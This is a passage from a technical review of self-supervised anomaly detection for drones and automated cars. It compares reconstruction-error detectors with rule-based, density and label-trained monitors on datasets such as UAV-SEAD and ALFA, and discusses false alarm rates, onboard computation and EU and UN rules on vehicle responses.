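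The table shows the effect of each part. It also includes 18 Gaussian mixture models, each covering one drone type in one manoeuvre. These simple density models score a segment by how improbable it is among healthy segments. Some of the false alarm rates were calculated from the published accuracy and detection rate.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
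| Plain autoencoder | 0.561 | 27% | 8% |
| With noise removal | 0.586 | 25% | 8% |
| With drone type and manoeuvre | 0.827 | 29% | 5% |
| With both | 0.884 | 91% | 30% |
| 18 density models, with noise removal | 0.865 | 68% | 14% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the autoencoder information about the drone's manoeuvre. Removing noise without that information barely helped. The density models scored within 0.02 of the full system, so the choice of network seems to matter less than separating the manoeuvres.

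The team set the threshold on held-out healthy segments to give a 5% false alarm rate, but the full system's rate was 29.6%. At 1,800 segments per hour of flight, that is more than 500 false alarms an hour instead of 90.

Ali and colleagues argue that this suits a drone, because a missed fault usually does more harm than a false alarm. They may be right, but they had chosen 5%, so an operator who relied on the calibration would have got six times as many alarms as expected. The high detection rate is partly due to the same calibration error, because a threshold that is too low also catches more faults.

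The noise removal seems to have caused the extra false alarms. Without it, the autoencoder with manoeuvre information had a false alarm rate of 4.6%, and the density models had about 6%. With it, both rates rose well above the target, possibly because the network cleans recordings similar to its training data better than new ones. The healthy segments used to set the threshold would then have had unusually low errors. The team did not check this, but an engineer could test it by calibrating on flights recorded on a different day from any used in training.

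The recordings also came from a chamber built to suppress echoes, with outdoor and other background noise mixed in afterwards. At the noisiest setting, the background noise was about three times as powerful as the drone's sound. Mixed-in noise does not reproduce how gusts change the load on a propeller and therefore its sound. The detector also needs a manoeuvre label in flight. An autopilot could supply one, but a real drone often climbs, turns and moves sideways at once, and none of the six labels describes that. A fourth model of drone would also have no label for its type.

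### Anomalies that nobody injected

Cutting a propeller gives a clearly labelled fault that starts at a known time. All the anomalies in UAV-SEAD happened on their own. The dataset has 1,396 flights, with over 52 hours of flying by quadrotors in six configurations. Most flights were indoors, in places such as warehouses and sports halls, and the average flight lasted a little over two minutes. Kabaoglu and Sariel sort the anomalies into four classes.

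| Class | Flights | Anomalous time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| External position (such as camera-based positioning) | 197 | 1 h 17 min |
| Global position (GPS) | 41 | 36 min |
| Altitude | 78 | 26 min |
| Mechanical and electrical | 47 | 13 min |

Half of the anomalous time involves positioning systems such as visual tracking, which can fail in poor light or during fast movement. Mechanical and electrical problems, the usual subject of injected-fault tests, account for about 8%. These proportions come from drones under development that flew mainly indoors, and would differ for a delivery fleet.

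Another 141 flights, about one in ten, looked abnormal to the reviewers but did not fit any class. Nobody had an independent record of the drone's true position, so the labels rest on expert judgement. They mark regions of interest rather than exact start times, so a detection delay measured on these flights would mean little.

In *AeroTSBoost*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several error-based detectors on this dataset with decision-tree methods trained on the labels. They cut the flights into 9.6-second windows with 87 channels. Their own method computes 18 simple statistics for each channel, such as the average, the range and the change from start to end, and combines them using many small decision trees. The table gives results on whole flights held out from training.

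| Detector | Uses labels | AUROC | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA reconstruction | No | 0.716 | 0.191 |
| LSTM autoencoder | No | 0.738 | 0.220 |
| Random forest | Yes | 0.930 | 0.612 |
| AeroTSBoost | Yes | 0.933 | 0.639 |

About 7% of all windows were anomalous, so random scores would have an average precision of roughly 0.07. The autoencoder does better but is far behind the trees. Wei and colleagues suggest that some failures score low because they are easy to reconstruct or forecast. Premise 3 (larger errors on abnormal data) would not hold for those failures. Labels alone do not explain the gap, since a linear classifier with the same labels and statistics reached only 0.241.

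The comparison favours methods that learn from labels, because the training and test flights contain the same four classes of anomaly. Their advantage might shrink on a new kind of fault. Even so, AeroTSBoost's average precision on held-out flights was only 0.10 for altitude anomalies, compared with 0.66 for external position anomalies, so some of these anomalies are hard to find with any method.

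Control and actuator signals contributed 34% of the trees' total gain, a measure of how much the splits improved the trees. The Kalman filter's own outputs, including innovations, contributed 17%. A learned detector may therefore work best if it uses the filter's outputs rather than replacing the filter. *TGTV* (2026) goes further by adding seven physical residuals to a drone's telemetry as inputs.

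Detectors can score much higher on injected faults than on real ones. Liu and Yue (2026), in *A Novel Transformer-Based Multivariate Spatio-Temporal Feature Fusion Method*, inserted offsets and stuck values into real recordings of a fixed-wing drone's control signals. Their reconstruction detector reached an F1 score of 0.994 for offsets and 0.995 for stuck values. F1 combines precision and detection rate, and 1 is perfect. The LSTM autoencoder on UAV-SEAD reached only 0.31, even with the threshold that worked best on the test labels. The two tests used different aircraft and models, so injection may not explain all of the difference, but a detector that scores well on one test could still do poorly on the other.

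Tests with physically damaged drones are more realistic but small. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) includes one set of 18 flights by a six-rotor drone, 12 of them with a blade chipped by 5% or 10%, and cautions against overinterpreting individual results.

### Sudden failures in real flight

*ALFA* (2019) is a widely used dataset of real fixed-wing drone flights in which researchers caused faults in the air. It has 66 minutes of normal flight and 13 minutes of flight after a fault. Sezgin (2026), in *Federated Flight Anomaly Detection with Self-Supervised Forecasting*, counts 36 failed flights among ALFA's 47, of which 23 lost engine power and 13 had faults in the rudder, elevator or ailerons.

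Sezgin trained a small network to forecast 52 channels a tenth of a second ahead from the previous five seconds. He used federated learning, which keeps raw recordings with their owners, by training copies of the network on separate groups of flights and averaging their weights. This made little difference to accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.908 compared with 0.904 for one network trained on all the data.

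Wind and payload change the errors from flight to flight, so the software compares each error with the median error in a 30-second window that ended five seconds earlier. It divides the difference by the typical spread in that window to get a score. Sezgin also required the score to stay above a threshold for some time before the software raised an alarm, and tried 56 combinations of settings.

| Threshold and required duration | Failed flights detected | Median delay | False alarms per hour | Detected by random alarms |
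| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate for each group, none | 87.8% | 0.44 s | 202 | 70% |
| Common, none | 87.2% | 0.72 s | 66 | 33% |
| Common, 0.5 s | 82.8% | 3.38 s | 8.2 | 5% |
| Common and higher, 2 s | 72.2% | 6.05 s | 4.4 | 3% |

The last column, which is not from Sezgin, estimates the share of failed flights that a detector would flag if it raised alarms at random at the same rate. ALFA has 13 minutes of flight after a fault, spread over 36 flights, for an average of about 22 seconds each. At λ alarms per second, the chance of at least one alarm in 22 seconds is 1 − e^(−22λ). At 202 alarms an hour, this is about 70%, so much of the 87.8% may be due to chance. One setting with no adjustment for the flight detected 96.1% of failures at 462 false alarms an hour, and random alarms at that rate would detect about 94%.

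The detection rate of 82.8% at 8.2 false alarms an hour is good evidence that the error responds to these failures, since few of the detections are likely to be chance alarms. However, that rate means a false alarm about every seven minutes. No setting reached one an hour, and the lowest rate was 4.1. Sezgin concludes that strong discrimination does not guarantee an acceptable false alarm rate.

With the same setting, holding out whole recording sessions rather than individual flights reduced detection from 82.8% to 71.1% and increased the median delay from 3.4 to 8.1 seconds, although the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.912 to 0.928. The scores still ranked abnormal moments above normal ones within a flight, but the threshold transferred poorly to unseen recording sessions.

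The moving comparison helps with wind but can hide a lasting fault. About 20 seconds after a fault begins, it fills more than half of the 30-second stretch, so the median starts to reflect the faulty flight and the score falls. A fault that grows over several minutes may never stand out. Testing on sudden faults, such as an engine cut in flight, cannot expose this weakness.

### Rules next to learned models

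A rule can be as simple as "the throttle must be zero before take-off". Park, Park and Kim (2021), in *Unsupervised Fault Detection on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, objected that engineers have to update rules for every type of fault, and proposed an autoencoder trained on safe flights instead. Tan, Minn and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones*, kept rules and added learned models to catch anomalies the rules miss. Their system, RADD, has 44 rules. An algorithm extracted most of them from simulated flight logs by looking for ranges that nearly always held, and drone experts contributed a few. Some rules apply throughout a flight and others only in one of five phases, such as take-off or landing. Five simple models, which look for clusters and outliers instead of predicting anything, vote on each log entry. RADD raises an alarm if a rule fails or a majority of the models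 vote for an alarm.

In simulation, RADD detected an average of 93.84% of abnormal entries across six types of anomaly, with false alarms on 2.33% of normal entries. Its rules alone matched the full system on five of the six types and averaged 87% across all six. On the sixth, a motor system running at 70% of its strength, the rules caught 28% of abnormal entries and the full system caught 68%. Learning helped there because a mild loss of power keeps every reading within its usual range.

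In the barometer test, the simulated sensor reported zero throughout the flight. The voting models caught only 2.5% of these entries because nothing changed suddenly, while the rules caught all of them. This was an easy case for the rules, because the one that fired checks that the barometer's status is 1, and the failed barometer's status was 0. A barometer stuck at 40 metres with a healthy status would pass this check.

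Tan and colleagues also tested DronLomaly, an earlier detector that forecasts sensor values with an LSTM network. With its threshold at two standard deviations, it raised alarms on 38% of entries from healthy missions, more than on entries with weakened motors (37%), moderate wind (31%) or a dead barometer (26%). Raising the threshold to three standard deviations lowered the false alarm rate only to 13%, and detection of a crash fell from 95% to 5%. The healthy missions followed random routes, whereas DronLomaly, according to Tan and colleagues, learns from one mission and then monitors the same mission. Its errors may therefore have reflected new routes more than faults.

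RADD's figures come from one simulator, and its false alarm rate comes from a single set of 278 log entries. Strong wind also counted as an anomaly, although an operator might want a drone to fly through it. The practical advantage of rules may be that they explain what is wrong, while a rise in reconstruction error does not. In a trial with 20 students, 18 correctly identified what was wrong when they had RADD's list of broken rules, and 3 did from the raw data.

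### Computing on board

All of this has to run on a small computer that may also be flying the drone. The Kalman filter already uses some of that computer's capacity. PX4 allows up to 16 filters in theory, but in development tests on one common type of flight processor, the load was acceptable with four.

RADD took about 1.3 seconds to check each log entry on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. One of its five models took 1.25 seconds of that because it refits to the training data at every check. Tan and colleagues consider this fast enough, but a drone that loses all thrust falls about 8 metres in 1.3 seconds. Dropping the slow model would cut the time to about 0.05 seconds, but the remaining four models could then tie when they vote.

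The acoustic detector is much larger but runs on a stronger board, an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Super. It processes each two-second segment of sound in about 20 milliseconds. The noise-removal model has about 145 million weights and takes 15 milliseconds, while the autoencoder has about 1 million and takes 2. Most of the delay comes from waiting for each segment to finish. The measurement used the board's highest power mode, which a drone may not be able to sustain for a whole flight.

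Models of telemetry need far less computation than models of sound or video. Sezgin's forecaster has about 33,000 weights, though he did not time it on a drone's computer. *Edge-Based Real-Time Fault Detection in UAV Systems* ran an LSTM autoencoder with 32 units per layer and a fast outlier detector on two embedded boards, and reports that running both in real time was feasible.

Other detectors cannot yet run in flight because they depend on readings that have not arrived yet. AeroTSBoost fills gaps in the telemetry by interpolating between the readings before and after them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that live use would require a method that uses only past readings, which could be less accurate.

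## Whether a high error means danger

Suppose a car travels at 50 kilometres per hour towards a lorry stopped 40 metres ahead. In each camera frame the lorry looks slightly larger than in the last, as a good world model would forecast from the car's speed and commands, so the prediction error can stay low until the impact. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the time to collision, 2.9 seconds, without any learned model.

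Premise 5, that alarms matter for safety and come early enough to act on, can fail even if the model and the threshold work as intended. The table gives an example of each combination of error and danger.

| | Safe | Dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High error | A drone trained on daytime flights makes a planned night flight | Another vehicle hits a car and spins it round |
| Low error | A car cruises along a familiar road | A car closes on a stopped lorry without braking |

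More night recordings would lower the error on the night flight and remove the false alarm, but more recordings would not help detect the lorry, because a better model would forecast its approach more accurately and so produce a lower error. The slow collisions that Xen's designers had in mind are also easy to forecast one vehicle at a time. In the falling-ball experiment, an ordinary landing scored higher than a ball passing through a solid platform.

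### Four faults on a small car

In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested reconstruction error on a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving model car, on an indoor track about 20 metres long. They trained a variational autoencoder on camera images from normal runs, then drove the car with darkened or blurred images, disturbed steering and throttle commands, or a camera feed that lagged and froze.

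The team had reason to expect that reconstruction error would miss the last two faults, because each image still looks normal. They therefore added a dynamics score, which is the Mahalanobis distance of 12 measurements from their normal pattern. The measurements describe the steering commands and the world model's behaviour, including how jerky the steering is, how long the image takes to respond to it, and how much repeated forecasts disagree. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing frames in faulty runs from frames in normal runs.

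| Fault | Reconstruction error | Dynamics score | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darkness | 0.899 | 0.608 | 0.897 |
| Blur | 0.798 | 0.516 | 0.785 |
| Disturbed commands | 0.813 | 0.669 | 0.843 |
| Delay and freezing | 0.809 | 0.558 | 0.810 |

Reconstruction error detected the control faults about as well as it detected blur. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the closed loop, in which the car's actions change what its camera records next. A steering fault pushes the car off its usual course until the view is unfamiliar. Dynamics faults that never change the camera's view would still need a separate score to detect them.

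The explanation is plausible, but off-course views must have been common in the training recordings too. The team labelled a frame unsafe when an overhead camera showed that the car was too far from its proper path, and only 52.5% of the frames from normal runs were safe by this measure. Some of the AUROC may reflect other differences between recording sessions, such as the light in the room.

The same labels show that error and danger were only loosely connected. In darkness, the fault that reconstruction error detected best, 63.4% of frames were safe, and with blur 70.7% were, so the car stayed on course more often than in normal runs. The share of safe frames was 47.6% with disturbed commands and 42.6% with a delayed feed. There were only 5 to 17 runs per fault, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a high error was clearly not enough to identify a car in trouble.

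### Lowering confidence in a safety forecast

Darkness impaired the car's ability to judge its own safety. A separate network used one image to predict whether the car would still be on course up to 50 frames later. The network also became overconfident, and its average AUROC fell from 0.944 on normal runs to 0.676 in darkness and about 0.76 or 0.77 with the other faults.

Mao and colleagues used the reconstruction error to correct the overconfidence. Their software takes the logarithm of the odds of staying safe and divides it by a number T, which grows with the error:

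T = T₀ exp(w₁ρ + w₂δ)

Here ρ is the scaled reconstruction error, δ is the dynamics score, and the software fits T₀, w₁ and w₂ to earlier data. If a forecast gives a 95% chance of safety, the odds are 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. If T is 3, dividing by T gives 0.98, which corresponds to a 73% chance of safety.

Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the forecasts come true. If forecasts of 90% come true 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2. Across the four faults, the best existing method had an average calibration error of 0.184, and the new method had 0.116. Part of the gain came from averaging the forecast over each image and eight slightly altered copies of it, which alone gave 0.162. Adding the reconstruction error accounted for the rest, and adding the dynamics score as well made no significant difference.

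The correction pulls every forecast towards 50%, including those that predict danger. With T at 3, a forecast of 5% safe becomes 27%. If the car brakes whenever the forecast is below 20%, a rise in the reconstruction error would cancel the braking. An engineer would have to set the braking limit above 50%, so that an unfamiliar view could trigger braking but not prevent it.

### Why the error may rise too late at speed

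If the view becomes unfamiliar only after the car drifts, the alarm cannot sound until then. Mao and colleagues also averaged the reconstruction error over 100 frames, which is ten seconds at ten frames per second.

Suppose a steering fault makes a full-sized car drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second on a motorway. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it starts to leave the lane after 1.7 seconds. If the view becomes unfamiliar only then, and each new frame has five times the normal error, the 100-frame average doubles after 25 frames, or 2.5 seconds. If the alarm comes at that point, the car is already about 1.2 metres over the line and, at 100 kilometres per hour, has travelled 117 metres since the fault began.

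A shorter average would react faster but raise more false alarms. Comparing the commanded steering with the car's measured rotation should reveal the fault before the drift becomes visible. The dynamics score did not include measured rotation, and it looked back over 100 frames. It still raised the AUROC for disturbed commands from 0.813 to 0.843, but it needed much more computation. Processing one sample from scratch took 525 milliseconds with the full method and 180 without the dynamics score, mostly because the world model had to run repeatedly to measure its uncertainty. Mao and colleagues suggest updating the scores only every ten frames and running them separately from the steering. This would avoid delaying the controls, but the alarm could still be delayed.

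### Hesitant drones

Reconstruction error can also measure how a vehicle makes decisions. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, studied simulated drones flying between box-shaped obstacles. When PX4's obstacle-avoidance software cannot find a clear route, it tends to turn the drone back and forth, because the drone's only obstacle camera faces forwards. The team called such unsteady commands "uncertainty".

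Their autoencoder receives the headings that the avoidance software commands over five seconds, as 25 numbers with their average subtracted. They trained it on windows for which the drone stayed more than 3 metres from obstacles over the next 50 seconds. Turning at a waypoint also briefly raises the error, so they averaged the error over four overlapping windows, which together cover 12.5 seconds.

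Three of the researchers labelled each test flight by hand as safe or unsafe and as certain or uncertain. In one test set of 189 flights, 50% of the uncertain flights were unsafe, and in another set of 542, 74% were. Of the unsafe flights, 36% in the smaller set and 11% in the larger one showed no significant uncertainty, and in these the drone chose a bad route without hesitating.

The autoencoder's alarms matched the uncertainty labels well, with a precision of 90% in one set and 96% in the other. The next table compares the alarms with safety instead.

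| | Unsafe flights, smaller set | Safe flights, smaller set | Unsafe flights, larger set | Safe flights, larger set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 13 | 17 | 120 | 42 |
| No alarm | 12 | 147 | 18 | 362 |

In the smaller set, 43% of alarms were for unsafe flights, and 52% of unsafe flights raised an alarm. In the larger set, the figures were 74% and 87%. In both sets, 10.4% of safe flights raised an alarm. Unsafe flights were common because a search algorithm had placed the obstacles to cause trouble. If one flight in 1,000 were unsafe, the 87% detection rate and the same false alarm rate would give about one correct alarm in 120.

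In the smaller set, the first alarm came on average 50 seconds before the drone got within 1 metre of an obstacle, and in the larger set 42 seconds before. SelfOracle's tests looked at most six seconds ahead. But much of this lead time came from the drones hesitating. In one example, the first alarm came about 90 seconds after take-off, and the drone hovered and turned in a small space before entering the unsafe area at around 300 seconds. The average distance to the obstacles at the first alarm was about 3.5 metres, which a drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover in about a third of a second.

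The simulations had no wind or moving obstacles. Khatiri and colleagues also did not compare the autoencoder with a simpler detector, such as one that measures how far the commanded heading swings in five seconds.

### Comparing a monitor with simple signals

A complicated monitor can predict failure well and still add nothing to a simpler one. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on 512 of VAD's internal numbers to predict when its plan would fail. They then trained the same kind of classifier on 24 numbers that need no access to the network's interior, namely the car's state, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path.

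The test used frames from nuScenes and several definitions of failure. In one, the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's over the next three seconds. In another, the car would touch the road boundary on the planned path but not on the human's. The table gives the AUROC.

| Monitor's input | Path far from the driver's | Contact with the road boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
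| Internal features | 0.868 | 0.780 |
| State, command and planned path | 0.924 | 0.818 |
| Both | 0.917 | 0.802 |

The probe's 0.868 would look impressive alone. The 24 simple numbers did better, and adding the internal features to them brought no measurable improvement.

The comparison in the middle column is partly circular because the planned path helps define the failure. The boundary test is fairer because its labels depend on a map that the simple monitor did not receive. On a third kind of failure, passing within a metre of another road user, the internal features and the simple signals performed about equally, at 0.705 and 0.703.

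Advani and colleagues also scored how unusual VAD's features were compared with its training data, without using failure labels. This is closer to a self-supervised alarm, although it measures rarity instead of prediction error. When failure meant either a path far from the driver's or a new collision, the AUROC was 0.500 for image features and 0.526 for bird's-eye-view features, compared with 0.900 for the simple signals.

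Unusual features were more useful in LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images. There the score predicted large errors in lane shape with an AUROC of up to 0.729. A classifier that received only the finished lane map did better, at 0.825.

These results are limited because nobody drove VAD's planned paths. The failures are disagreements with the human driver on recorded trips, and many concern speed more than steering. After three seconds, 79% of the eligible plans were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human driver, and 32% were more than a metre to the side. The data also come from ordinary drives, where novelty should be least useful. The simple monitor learned from labelled failures, which are scarce.

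Even so, the audit suggests a test for any error-based monitor. An engineer should first build the best monitor possible from signals the vehicle already has, such as speed, commands, the planned path, distance to obstacles and the Kalman filter's test ratios. The engineer should then add the prediction error and count how many more dangerous events the combined monitor catches in time at the same false alarm rate.

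Testing the two monitors separately doesn't show whether the error-based one catches events that the simple one misses. Suppose that, at one false alarm an hour, the simple monitor catches 60 of 100 dangerous events and the error-based one catches 50. If all 50 are among the 60, the error-based monitor adds no detections. If 20 of the 50 are events that the simple monitor misses, the combination could catch up to 80, although the two would have to share the allowance of one false alarm an hour.

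The test should also score each type of manoeuvre separately. Advani and colleagues found that the driving command alone predicted which plans had a final direction more than 10 degrees off, with an AUROC of 0.795. Such errors are common in turns, so the classifier could score well by recognising turns. On strongly curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance.

Error-based monitors have their best chance on failures that nobody has labelled. An engineer can simulate this by leaving one kind of failure, such as actuator faults, out of the simple monitor's training data and including it in the test. In the DonkeyCar study, reconstruction error beat the safety network's confidence and a measure of its internal features, but the study did not compare it with a monitor based on the car's speed and measured turning rate.

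### What a vehicle can do after an alarm

Even a good alarm helps only if the vehicle can respond usefully. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles, lists several responses, including lowering the maximum speed, stopping, avoiding a collision and getting help from a remote operator.

The regulation requires a stopping vehicle to aim for a deceleration of at most 4 metres per second squared and to come to a standstill in the safest possible place. Harder braking is allowed after a severe failure. At that deceleration, a car at 50 kilometres per hour needs 24 metres and 3.5 seconds to stop, and a car at 100 kilometres per hour needs 96 metres and 7 seconds. Slowing from 50 to 30 kilometres per hour would shorten a later stop from 24 metres to 9, and would do little harm if the alarm were false.

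How much a needless response matters depends on precision. Suppose an alarm is correct with probability p, responding to a correct alarm avoids harm of size H, and every response costs C. Responding is worthwhile on average if

pH > C

In the SelfOracle example where one window in 10,000 was abnormal, about one alarm in 600 was correct, so responding to every alarm would be justified only if each correct alarm prevented more than 600 times the harm each response caused. Slowing down for a few seconds might meet that condition, but stopping in a motorway lane probably would not, because another vehicle could hit the stationary car.

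Official reports may not capture this downside. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, has an entry titled *ADS guidance and interpretation document* that summarises proposed guidance for the new United Nations rules on automated driving. The rules specify when a vehicle must reach a safe final state, but not how. Under the guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. In another proposal on the site, the engineering organisation SAE notes that the rules require no report when a vehicle stops in an unsafe place or when conflicts occur on the way.

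Handing over to a person takes time too. Under the 2022 EU text, a remote operator can request a stop but cannot drive the car, and a car with a driver's seat can switch to manual driving only at a standstill. China's new mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, also covers systems that rely on a person to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the car must perform a stopping manoeuvre itself if that person does not respond.

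Khatiri and colleagues suggest sending the alarm to both the autopilot and the remote pilot, who may be watching many drones. They cite an American approval for one pilot to supervise up to 20 at a test site. If each of 20 drones raised 8.2 false alarms an hour, the rate at one of Sezgin's settings, the pilot would receive one every 22 seconds on average. The autopilot could respond instead by making a quadrotor hover if it has enough battery, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving. Landing at once can be dangerous when there is a road or water below.

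### What official guidance asks for

The EU regulation requires an automated driving system to diagnose its own faults and to evaluate whether it can still perform the whole driving task. The system must also recognise the limits of the conditions it was designed for. The manufacturer defines these conditions, which can include rain, fog, light, time of day, road type and geographical area. The 2022 text does not prescribe reconstruction error or any other detection method.

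A high reconstruction error on a foggy evening could help to meet the requirement about operating conditions, even if no crash is imminent. But a clock can check the time of day and GPS can check the area, so the error again has to add information that simple signals don't provide. When the system reaches the limits of its operating conditions, it must stop the vehicle and warn any operator. A manufacturer that used reconstruction error alone to detect those limits would have to stop the car at every alarm, including those caused by a brightly painted bus.

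The system must also record each such stop, with the reason where appropriate. An autoencoder's error is only a number, so the manufacturer would need other signals to explain the stop. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026. It adds provisions for automated valet parking and removes limits on the number of vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

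The United Nations (2026) sent governments a draft regulation on automated driving systems on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system and must monitor their vehicles' performance after release. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules depend more on this monitoring and on a safety case, an argument backed by evidence, than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer relying on an error-based alarm would therefore have to justify its detection rate and false alarm rate in its safety case. An amendment proposed in June, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require a description of how the system responds to failures, for example by using backup systems or removing automated functions.

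Aviation guidance addresses monitoring more directly, but the detailed rules are still proposals. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. The consultation covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA's *CoDANN II*, an earlier report with the company Daedalean, has sections on out-of-distribution detection and on monitoring a network that detects other air traffic from images.

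According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance lists three things to monitor during operation: the input, the output and the network's internal representation of the situation. Reconstruction error on camera images can be used to monitor the input. The paper warns that an image can look valid and the output can be confident while the network lacks the internal features it needs for a correct answer, so an input monitor would raise no alarm. It proposes checking for those features directly and discarding the output if they are absent. By Advani and colleagues' test, this check is worth adding only if it catches bad landing estimates that simpler signals miss.
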